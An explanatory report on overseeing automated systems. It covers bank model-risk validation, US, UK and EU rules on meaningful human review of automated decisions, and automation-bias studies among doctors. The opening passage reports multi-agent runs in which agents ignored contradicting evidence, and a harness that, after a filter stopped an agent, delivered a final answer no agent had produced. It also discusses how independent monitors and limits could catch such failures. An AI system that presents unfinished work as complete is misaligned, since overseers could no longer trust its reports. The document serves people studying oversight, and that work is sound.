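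Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find where each error began and what could have caught it. Errors typically began about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. At Knight, people similarly missed the chance to act on the 97 e-mails.

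The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents fail, and most of the tasks were research questions in which an agent could do little damage. Claude, an AI model, did the analysis, with high confidence in fewer than half of the cases. Even so, the pattern suggests that a separate reviewer, human or automated, should look for contradicting evidence while the agent is still working. Trading firms already have a similar check in the independent risk function, which monitors trading alongside the trader.

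In the study, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Some frameworks that restore an agent to an earlier point can also make it repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

Stopping an agent can also leave the system in an unsafe state. In one set of 58 runs, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent 26 times, and the surrounding software then delivered a final answer that no agent had produced. In a bank, an officer could receive what looks like a finished summary of an application that the agent never finished reading. A stopped agent should leave a clear notice that the work is incomplete and a list of what it has already sent, bought or changed.

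### What a limit can count

Limits work well in trading because every order has a price and a quantity, and every order passes through a point where software can check both. A firm can also state in advance how much it can afford to lose. A few things about an agent's activity can be measured in a similar way, such as money spent, messages sent or files deleted, and caps on these are worth setting because they are easy to enforce. But a cap on messages ignores their content, so an e-mail that reveals an applicant's debts to an employer counts the same as one that asks for a payslip.

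Market manipulation is a trading harm of this kind, because it depends on what an order is meant to achieve, and a single manipulative order can look normal. The EU regulation requires firms to run surveillance software that looks for suspicious patterns, rather than relying on order limits to catch manipulation. The software must produce alerts by the next trading day, and people then investigate them. The regulation allows a delay here that it doesn't allow for oversized orders.

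An agent's deployer could divide the work in the same way. Software would enforce numerical limits and outright bans, and the deployer would keep these rules where the agent can't change them, even with an administrator's account. Staff would review a sample of the remaining actions the next day, provided the bank can still correct them by then. Only actions that can't be undone would require approval beforehand. For the document-collecting agent, these would be the letters to employers and perhaps one or two other kinds of action, and the bank would have to keep the number of approval requests low enough for an officer to read each one.

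## Banks: independent challenge of the model

A bank that restricts a system with order limits and approval prompts must still decide whether to rely on the model at all. American bank supervisors have had guidance on this since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a letter known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

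According to the letter, a model can cause harm because it is wrong, or because it is sound but used for something it doesn't suit. For example, a model trained on salaried borrowers could rank them well but do badly when the bank starts lending to market traders.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, explains the three conditions for effective challenge in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

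The condition on incentives means the people who validate a model should generally not have built it, use it or gain from its approval. The bank can also tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. Users can challenge a model too, but they are less likely to object to results that favour them. For example, a loan desk with a sales target will complain quickly if a model rejects too many applicants, but may never mention it if the model approves too many.

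Competence covers both the mathematics and the business. Validators can get information from the model's developer but shouldn't rely on the developer alone.

Influence means that validators have explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and that they report to someone senior enough to get problems fixed. The guidance suggests that a bank can demonstrate this influence through a pattern of cases where validation led it to change a model or how it used one.

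### Validating the loan model

Suppose the loan-ranking model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. The bank bought the model, so the bank's validators may never see the code. Under the 2011 guidance, they still have to validate the bank's use of it. They ask the software company for its development evidence and test results, and check whether the training data resemble the bank's applicants. They also rely more on tests that don't require the code. They might raise an applicant's income by €10 and see whether the applicant's rank jumps, which would suggest an unstable model, or compare the rankings with a credit bureau's scores.

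The most informative test is probably back-testing, which compares forecasts with what actually happened in a period that the developers didn't use. The validators run the model on 20,000 older loans whose first year is over:

| Group | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | 95% range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 80–120 | 97 |
| Medium risk | 6,000 | 3% | 180 | 154–206 | 171 |
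| High risk | 4,000 | 8% | 320 | 286–354 | 309 |
| One district, across risk groups | 1,500 | 6% | 90 | 72–108 | 60 |

For *n* loans with a predicted default rate *p*, the 95% range for the number of defaults is *np* ± 1.96√(*np*(1 − *p*)). This assumes that borrowers default independently of each other. A factory closure can push many into default at once, so a careful validator would allow a wider range.

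All three risk groups pass, but the model predicted 90 defaults in the district and only 60 occurred. It overstated the risk there by half and so ranked those applicants too low. Luck would produce a gap this large in only about one district in a thousand. Falling outside the range is weak evidence on its own, because if the bank has 20 districts, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so by luck.

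The test is also limited to people who received a loan, because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If the bank's earlier process also turned away too many people from this district, the data that would show it don't exist.

Validators should agree on thresholds before they see the results. The bank might decide that no district with more than 1,000 loans may differ from its forecast by over 20%. The district fails that test, which blocks the release. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank shouldn't use a model with significant deficiencies until it has resolved them, except under very tight constraints. It should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix. Here the bank could release the model everywhere else and have officers assess applicants from this district without it. When the software company delivers a corrected version, the validators run both versions on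 the same loans to see whether the new one does better.

The choice of thresholds matters because the guidance is mainly about harm to the bank. If a model understates risk, the bank loses money on bad loans. If it overstates risk, the bank loses some interest, but applicants lose the chance to buy a home or start a business. A validator who looks only for unexpected losses could approve a model that overstates risk, so the thresholds have to catch errors in both directions.

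Validation continues after release. Defaults take a year to show up, so the bank also needs early warnings, such as missed first payments. It should track overrides as well. If loan officers often override the model, or if the loans they approve after the model scored them as too risky turn out well, the model probably needs revision.

### What an examiner would read

A bank examiner, who inspects the bank on a supervisor's behalf, should be able to follow the district finding through the file:

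| Document | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Model inventory | The model's purpose, inputs, restrictions and last update, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations |
| Validation report | What the validators tested, the results, the main limitations and the decision |
| Minutes and issue log | Who raised the district problem, what the bank changed and when |
| List of exceptions | Any use of the model before validation was complete, with a deadline for finishing it |
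| Monitoring reports | Missed payments, drift and the results of overrides |
| Internal audit report | Whether the validators had the skills, incentives and standing to object |

The minutes are the most useful of these as evidence of oversight, because the validation report can show only that somebody found the problem. Evidence that the finding had an effect has to come from the minutes and the later version of the model.

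### What the 2026 revision changed

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with a new letter, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, and now describes its conditions as expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. Many of the specific expectations are weaker:

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
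|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Banks should maintain one for the whole firm | Keeping one is common industry practice |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Use before validation | Possible where data are lacking, with other controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with attention to limitations |
| Limits on use | Control staff should have the authority to impose them | One example of a control when validation is incomplete |
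| Severe faults | Reject the model | Adjustment or redevelopment may be warranted |
| Overrides | Analyse the reasons and the results | No mention in the part on monitoring |

The new letter also states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

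A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for them. Other AI models remain covered. The guidance would apply to an American bank's loan-ranking model, but not to the agent that collects missing documents. If the bank replaced the ranking model with a language model that read each application and proposed a rank, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the decision would be just as important and the system harder to examine.

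This gap may be temporary. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of 9 July, they had not yet issued the request, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC has also withdrawn its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

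There is a reasonable case for some of these changes. A large bank may have many minor models, and fully reviewing each one every year takes validators away from the few that could do serious damage. SR 26-2 lets a bank only monitor its immaterial models and concentrate on the rest. This is a reason to review unimportant models less often, but not to remove from the guidance the advice to reject a model with severe faults or the authority of control staff to restrict one.

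### The British approach

The UK has kept more of the original structure. The Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) supervisory statement *SS1/23* (2023) took effect in May 2024 for banks that are allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It covers every model that informs a business decision, whether the bank built or bought it and whatever the technology, so unlike the American guidance, it does not exclude generative AI. Since 16 April 2026, the day before the American agencies published SR 26-2, the PRA has also expected these banks to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23, as its *LIAF01/26* (2026) announced.

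Two of the PRA's expectations directly address the problem of influence. According to its *Overview of the principles*, a bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and whoever approves a model must make sure the bank carries out the validators' recommendations for fixing it. In the loan example, the approver would have to follow up on the district finding after the validators presented it.

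Banks seem to apply these principles unevenly to AI. Jaywing's *The PRA’s AI roundtable* reports that a PRA review found banks applied several core expectations inconsistently, especially to opaque and fast-changing models. Jaywing is a consultancy that advises banks on these matters, so it has an interest in the problem, but the banks' own comments are consistent with its account. At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants said their traditional approach to validation wouldn't be sustainable as generative and agentic AI spread. That approach depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is often not feasible for these systems. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

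The technical point is sound, though regulated firms naturally prefer requirements they can meet. Back-testing the loan model required a clear outcome, default or no default, but not access to the model's code. Many uses of generative AI have no outcome that is as easy to count. Before validators can back-test a system that summarises applications, someone has to decide what counts as a bad summary and then read enough summaries to find out how often bad ones occur.

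### Doubts about the human in the loop

Participants at those roundtables also said that agentic AI challenges the idea of a human-in-the-loop. Members of an AI advisory group made a similar point in the Bank of England's February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). By May, officials were also voicing doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered overall accountability more important than a human-in-the-loop. In June, the FSB began consulting on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, addressed to senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

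The loan example supports part of this view. The bank could double the number of officers who check individual files and still miss the district problem. A senior manager who is accountable for the model, however, has a reason to fund the back-test. Accountability for the whole process also covers choices that no officer makes, such as which model to buy and how many files each officer receives.

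Others in the industry still want a person in the loop. *AI assistants for human overseers?* (Bowie, 2026) notes that speakers at a Bloomberg event in October stressed the importance of having one. There are good reasons to agree. A model can pass every validation test and still be wrong about one applicant because someone typed an income of €3,000 instead of €30,000, and a back-test of 20,000 loans won't correct that file. Officers' overrides also help validators find faults in the model, and a bank that removed the officers would lose that information. A borrower may also have a legal right to human review, whoever is accountable for the model.

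Holding senior managers accountable also has limits, because they depend on what other people find and report, as Knight Capital's chief executive did. It therefore works better alongside checks on cases and models than in place of them.

### When challenge becomes paperwork

The people who do look for faults may not get much attention. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a comment piece on the trade news site Risk.net, describes banks where managers note warnings from model risk teams but rarely act urgently unless a regulator steps in. In some firms, when a model gives an inconvenient result, managers press the team until the result looks more acceptable. A former head of model risk at a large American bank told the site that when banks don't believe in independent challenge, they often appoint a chief risk officer from the business side, who will make sure risk concerns don't get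 in the way of business.

These accounts come from conversations with mostly unnamed practitioners who have reasons to want more influence, so the accounts don't establish how common the problem is. But they suggest that some banks act on challenge mainly because supervisors might criticise them if they don't, which is a reason to worry about the promise of no criticism in SR 26-2. The piece also reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a banking industry group, had advocated scrapping SR 11-7, which alarmed the same banks' model risk managers.

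A bank can have a complete inventory, an up-to-date validation report for every model and a committee that meets each month, and still change nothing. An examiner who suspects this could check whether the bank loosened a threshold after a model failed it, or kept renewing a "temporary" exception. Another sign would be a validation team that has not delayed a release in several years, although that could also mean the developers are very good. To tell the difference, the examiner could pick a few findings logged as resolved and ask for the model versions from before and after. If the bank closed the district finding but the new version still predicts 90 defaults for the same 1,500 loans, and the bank hasn't restricted the model's use in that district, it hasn't addressed the problem.

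## Decisions about individuals: legal tests for real human review

A bank can correct its model after a back-test and still leave a rejected applicant with a wrong decision. Data-protection law is concerned with the decision about the applicant. Its rules on automated decisions may not apply if a person is properly involved in the decision. When they do apply, the applicant may have the right to ask a person to review it. Human review doesn't protect the applicant if the reviewer only confirms the software's output, so regulators and courts have had to define what counts as real human review.

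### Europe's rule against token reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

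Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, human review doesn't count if the reviewer routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. A single click by a loan officer is therefore not enough to take a decision outside Article 22, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

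Courts have also examined whether a formal human sign-off reflected real review. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had blocked drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was not much more than symbolic.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who could not get a loan asked the agency about her data. It told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the details secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

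The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with low scores. The judges were concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender may not know how the agency calculated the score, so nobody could explain the refusal to the applicant.

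The ruling matters for any oversight arrangement that involves two companies. Suppose the software company from the earlier examples calculated the loan scores itself and sent them to the bank. The bank could employ 50 loan officers, but if they almost always refused applicants with low scores, the software company might itself be making automated decisions. It would then need to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22, and might need its own staff to reconsider scores.

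### The UK: permission with safeguards

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards. Stricter conditions apply if a decision relies on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

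Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the loan officer's involvement is meaningful, the bank doesn't owe the applicant these particular safeguards.

The new law doesn't define "meaningful" human involvement, but Article 22A requires anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A loan decision based mostly on a credit score would therefore need closer scrutiny than one in which software only checked an address. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

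The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, set out what it expects of reviewers in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the earlier law. Reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The bank would therefore need records of the officers' reasoning, especially if they agreed with the system at a high rate.

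### California's three-part test

California's new regulations, which apply from 1 January 2027, define human involvement in more detail, with three conditions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Reviewers must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on what they find.

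If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology hasn't "substantially replaced" human decision-making and the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Otherwise, the business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology and how, and give them access to information about the decision. It must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the result, with exceptions that include some hiring and admissions tools.

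The regulations also leave out many smaller businesses because they cover only companies that meet a threshold in the state's privacy law, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. According to the National Law Review, critics objected during drafting that an early definition of the technology could cover spreadsheets and calculators.

California's second condition matters most. A recruiter who understands a match score and is free to ignore it still fails the test if they never open the application. But none of the three conditions mentions time, so a recruiter with the necessary knowledge and authority might meet them all by opening each file briefly, even with 200 applications to get through before lunch.

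### When Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado has gone furthest in specifying evidence. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential government services, and has no exemption for small organisations. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Protection therefore depends more on the rights of individual applicants.

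The law applies to a tool that "materially influences" a decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor (a "non-de minimis" factor, in legal language) and must affect the outcome. In August 2026 the attorney general proposed two ways to interpret this, set out in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026):

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the output is too minor to count | Its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
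| If other information mattered more | The output can still count | The output may be too minor |
| Examples of evidence that it didn't count | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a fixed rule such as a minimum grade | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and subject knowledge to decide |

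If a manager is torn between two candidates after long interviews and picks the one with the higher score, the score clearly counts under Standard 1 because it decided the choice. Under Standard 2, the manager could argue that the interviews mattered much more. The attorney general chose Standard 2 in a revised draft in October. Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis", but Standard 2 gives employers more reason to do a proper review.

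The attorney general adopted the final version on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes its central provisions. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a hiring decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker:

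- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had the necessary expertise in the subject;
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Time is the notable addition to the August proposals, and it is easy to check. A manager who spends 90 minutes on 87 applications has about one minute for each, which is too short for most people to read a CV and a work sample.

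The last item on the list, a decision against the output, was also treated differently in the August and October drafts, which applied the presumption only if the outcome was consistent with the output. The adopted wording that Staney quotes drops that condition and lets the employer offer a decision against the output as evidence. So the presumption would initially favor a candidate whom the tool recommended and the manager rejected, though the employer could easily rebut it.

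### The hiring example, both ways

The rules apply these tests to a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it if the manager "can provide evidence of the review".

Interview notes and comments on the work samples would be natural evidence, but they should date from before the decision, since notes written after a complaint prove much less. If the rebuttal succeeds, the law doesn't cover this use of the tool, and rejected candidates have no right under it to an explanation or a second look.

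In the other version, the manager hires the top name on the ranked list without looking at anything else. The employer then has no evidence to rebut the presumption. Even if the manager had 20 years of experience and full authority to choose someone else, the manager didn't use them in making this decision.

Many real cases fall between the two. In one example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, an employer's tool selects 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Suppose the manager then interviews all 10 with great care. The interview notes are good evidence about those 10 people, but not about the other 77, whom the tool ranked too low to be interviewed. Unless the employer has separate evidence that somebody looked at the 77 applications, it has to treat those applicants as people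 whom the tool helped to reject.

The law also excludes tools that people use only to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. This makes sense for a program that sorts applications by date, but a summary can influence a decision as much as a score does. If a language model condenses a ten-page application to five lines and leaves out the candidate's best reference, the manager may reject the candidate because of that omission, even though the model gave no score.

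### Agreement is not proof of influence

Business groups objected to the presumption. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds, so the better the tool is, the more often the presumption would apply to careful reviewers. Crenshaw wanted the attorney general to delete the condition that the output match the outcome and rely on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review. He also wanted the law to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people.

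CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained more broadly in July that Colorado's "non-de minimis" threshold was much lower than California's, which is met only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

Crenshaw is right that agreement alone proves little. But if the condition has been removed, the presumption now also covers decisions that went against the tool, which the Chamber may not like. His argument also doesn't show that the employer should be excused from producing the evidence. Only the employer knows what the manager read and when, and a rejected candidate has no way to find out.

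Recording a reviewer's judgement before they see the tool's recommendation can show whether they agreed with the tool independently or were influenced by it. Suppose a manager marks 200 applicants as "interview" or "reject" without seeing the tool's recommendations, and disagrees with the tool about 50 of them. The manager then sees the recommendations and changes 30 of those 50 decisions to match. The final decisions now agree with the tool in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. Because the first judgements were recorded, the employer can show that the manager reached 150 of those 180 decisions independently and changed the other 30 after seeing the recommendations. The final decisions alone would not show how much of the agreement came from the tool.

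The record therefore helps the employer in the 150 cases, but it is strong evidence that the tool influenced the decision for any of the 30 applicants whom the manager rejected only after seeing the recommendation. These applicants should get an explanation and the chance to challenge the decision, even though the manager may have been right to change it, for example because the tool spotted a missing qualification.

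The attorney general chose Standard 2, which, unlike Standard 1, did not list a recorded first judgement as evidence. An employer can presumably still use such a record to show an independent review.

### The second look

If the law covers the tool, a rejected candidate has rights that the employer must honor by set deadlines. Suppose an employer rejects someone on 1 March 2027. It must explain the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days, by 31 March. If the candidate asks for more information on 5 April, the employer has 15 days to respond, until 20 April. If the candidate also requests a human review on 5 April, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days, by 15 April, and finish the review within 45 days, by 20 May. Staney adds that AI "may not assist" in this review.

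By 20 May the job will probably have gone to someone else. The August draft required employers to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". A landlord might be able to keep a tenant's lease running for 45 days, but few employers would hold a vacancy open that long for every candidate who asks for a review.

The statute requires a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. The August draft added that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. It also barred senior management from steering the reviewer and required the employer to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Under the draft, the training must cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the tool considers, and the subject itself.

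The draft also required the reviewer to choose a kind of review that could change the outcome. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its tool counted several breaches of the rental agreement, although the company had investigated some of these and cleared the tenant. Running the tool again wouldn't help, because it would still lack that information, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In a second version, the data are correct and the tenant has always paid on time, so the reviewer suspects a fault in the tool and has to examine it.

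A third example is less convincing. A shop's tool rejects a customer's application for a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the tool worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the limit, and confirms the decision without looking at the underlying evidence. That may be enough for a store card with a simple cut-off, but this kind of check can't catch mistakes that are part of a system's design. The loan model that ranked one district too low would also pass, since it worked as its developers had built it.

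The right to a review applies only as far as a review is "commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, this depended on factors such as the harm, whether it can be reversed, the cost, the organisation's size and the availability of qualified reviewers. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, and the deployer needed specific evidence to prove otherwise.

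The answer to the consumer had to state what kind of review took place, what the reviewer considered and why they confirmed or changed the decision. The reasons had to address the consumer's evidence, not just repeat the tool's general logic. The deployer also had to keep a record of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, the result and a written justification.

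Crenshaw objected that the October version of these provisions was more prescriptive than the statute. He argued that the law calls for a review process with a trained and authorised person and doesn't justify the further detail. This is a fair reading of the statute, which contains little detail about review. But a reviewer who reports to the original decision-maker may be unwilling to disagree with them, even if formally trained and authorised to do so.

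The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the attorney general to strengthen the rules. EPIC also testified at the October hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student whose filed comment appears as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asked for records of what reviewers considered. The August draft required a record only of the evidence "available to the reviewer", so a record could list 40 documents when the reviewer had opened only two.

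Thornhill also argued that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it. That conflicts with another of Crenshaw's requests, that companies disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself, since competitors or fraudsters could use scores to work out how a model operates. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). It held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but that a complex formula isn't a useful explanation. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For a rejected borrower, "with €300 more monthly income, the score would have passed" is more useful than the score alone, and it reveals little about the model.

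### Adopted but not enforceable yet

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules were still not final in early December, and enforcement is suspended for now. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in court in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The attorney general agreed on 27 April to suspend enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions, and the legislature replaced the law less than a month later. The suspension also covers the new law and lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, according to Staney.

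After that, only the attorney general can bring cases. Companies will have 60 days to correct a violation, and individuals get no new right to sue. The National Law Review gives the maximum fine as $20,000 per violation. If each missing explanation counted as a separate violation, an employer that ignored all 77 applicants in the earlier example could face up to $1.54 million in fines.

At the October hearing, technology and banking groups asked for more time to prepare and complained about possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw had asked for a grace period, staged deadlines or at least 12 months after publication of the final rules. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement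 decisions. The lawsuit may give companies some of the extra time anyway, though they can't plan around the date of a judgment.

### From legal elements to software

Most of these legal tests can become features of the hiring software:

| Legal element | Source | Possible feature |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement independent of the output | Colorado's Standard 1 | The manager saves a decision and a reason before the score appears |
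| Review of other information | EU guidelines, California, Colorado | The file records which documents the manager opened |
| Enough time | Colorado | A limit on applications per session |
| Authority | EU guidelines, California, Colorado | Disagreeing with the tool takes no more steps than agreeing |
| Expertise | EU guidelines, Colorado | Applications for nursing jobs go only to people who know nursing |
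| Decision against the output | Colorado | The log stores the output next to the final decision |
| Independent second reviewer | Colorado's August draft | The software won't assign a review to the original decision-maker or their subordinates |
| Deadlines | Colorado | A clock for each request, with a warning before days 10 and 45 |

Some of these features are easier than others to satisfy without thinking. A manager can open every document without reading it, or leave a file on the screen while doing something else. The first judgement is harder to fake because the manager must record it before seeing the tool's score. This works only if the software hides the score everywhere. Listing applicants by rank, or e-mailing the top five in advance, reveals the tool's answer before the manager opens the first file. The list should therefore stay in random order until the manager has saved a judgement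 on each applicant.

An employer that buys a tool to reduce 87 applications to 10 won't want a manager to spend considerable time assessing all 87 first. It could have a manager make the first judgement only for the applicants it interviews, and accept that the law covers its treatment of the other 77. It would then owe those 77 an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, a review on request. Providing these would probably take less time than reading every application twice.

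The ban on AI in the second review also needs careful design. The reviewer has to know what data the tool used and which factors mattered to tell whether it made a mistake. The software could show this information only after the reviewer has read the candidate's own evidence. The software should also leave out AI-written summaries of the file. The August draft barred only "ADMT", the law's term for automated decision-making technology, which excludes tools that merely summarise. An employer could therefore argue that such a summary is allowed, even if it omits the document the candidate sent to correct the first decision.

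## Why human reviewers miss errors

Under Colorado's rules, an employer can defend a hiring decision by showing that the manager had the time, expertise and authority to disagree with the software. A manager who has all three can still overlook a wrong output. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how many follow the wrong advice.

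### Doctors given wrong advice

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

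| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real product, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The figures also compare reading with wrong suggestions to reading with correct ones, not to reading without any, so part of each gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave.

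Language models can mislead doctors too, even those trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

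Experience usually helps reviewers catch AI errors, but a hospital can't rely on seniority alone. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation from October 2026, wrong risk estimates cut correct decisions about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%. Diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among doctors early in their specialist training. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, some with false alarms from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm scans as normal without the AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated the same share as normal either way. Still, Dratsch's most experienced readers got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

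A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake unaided. To account for this, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, generated the AI's suggestions in every consultation but showed them in only some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors handled 260 simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. One author is affiliated with the tool's maker.

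*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial with pathologists. In 120 readings where the AI displayed a wrong prediction, the final diagnosis matched it 93 times. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the match alone doesn't show deference. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the AI and switched to its wrong diagnosis. At most 39 readings can have started with a correct diagnosis: these 12, the 26 that ended with one, and the one remaining reading. Pathologists therefore switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis in at least three in ten of the readings where they had been right.

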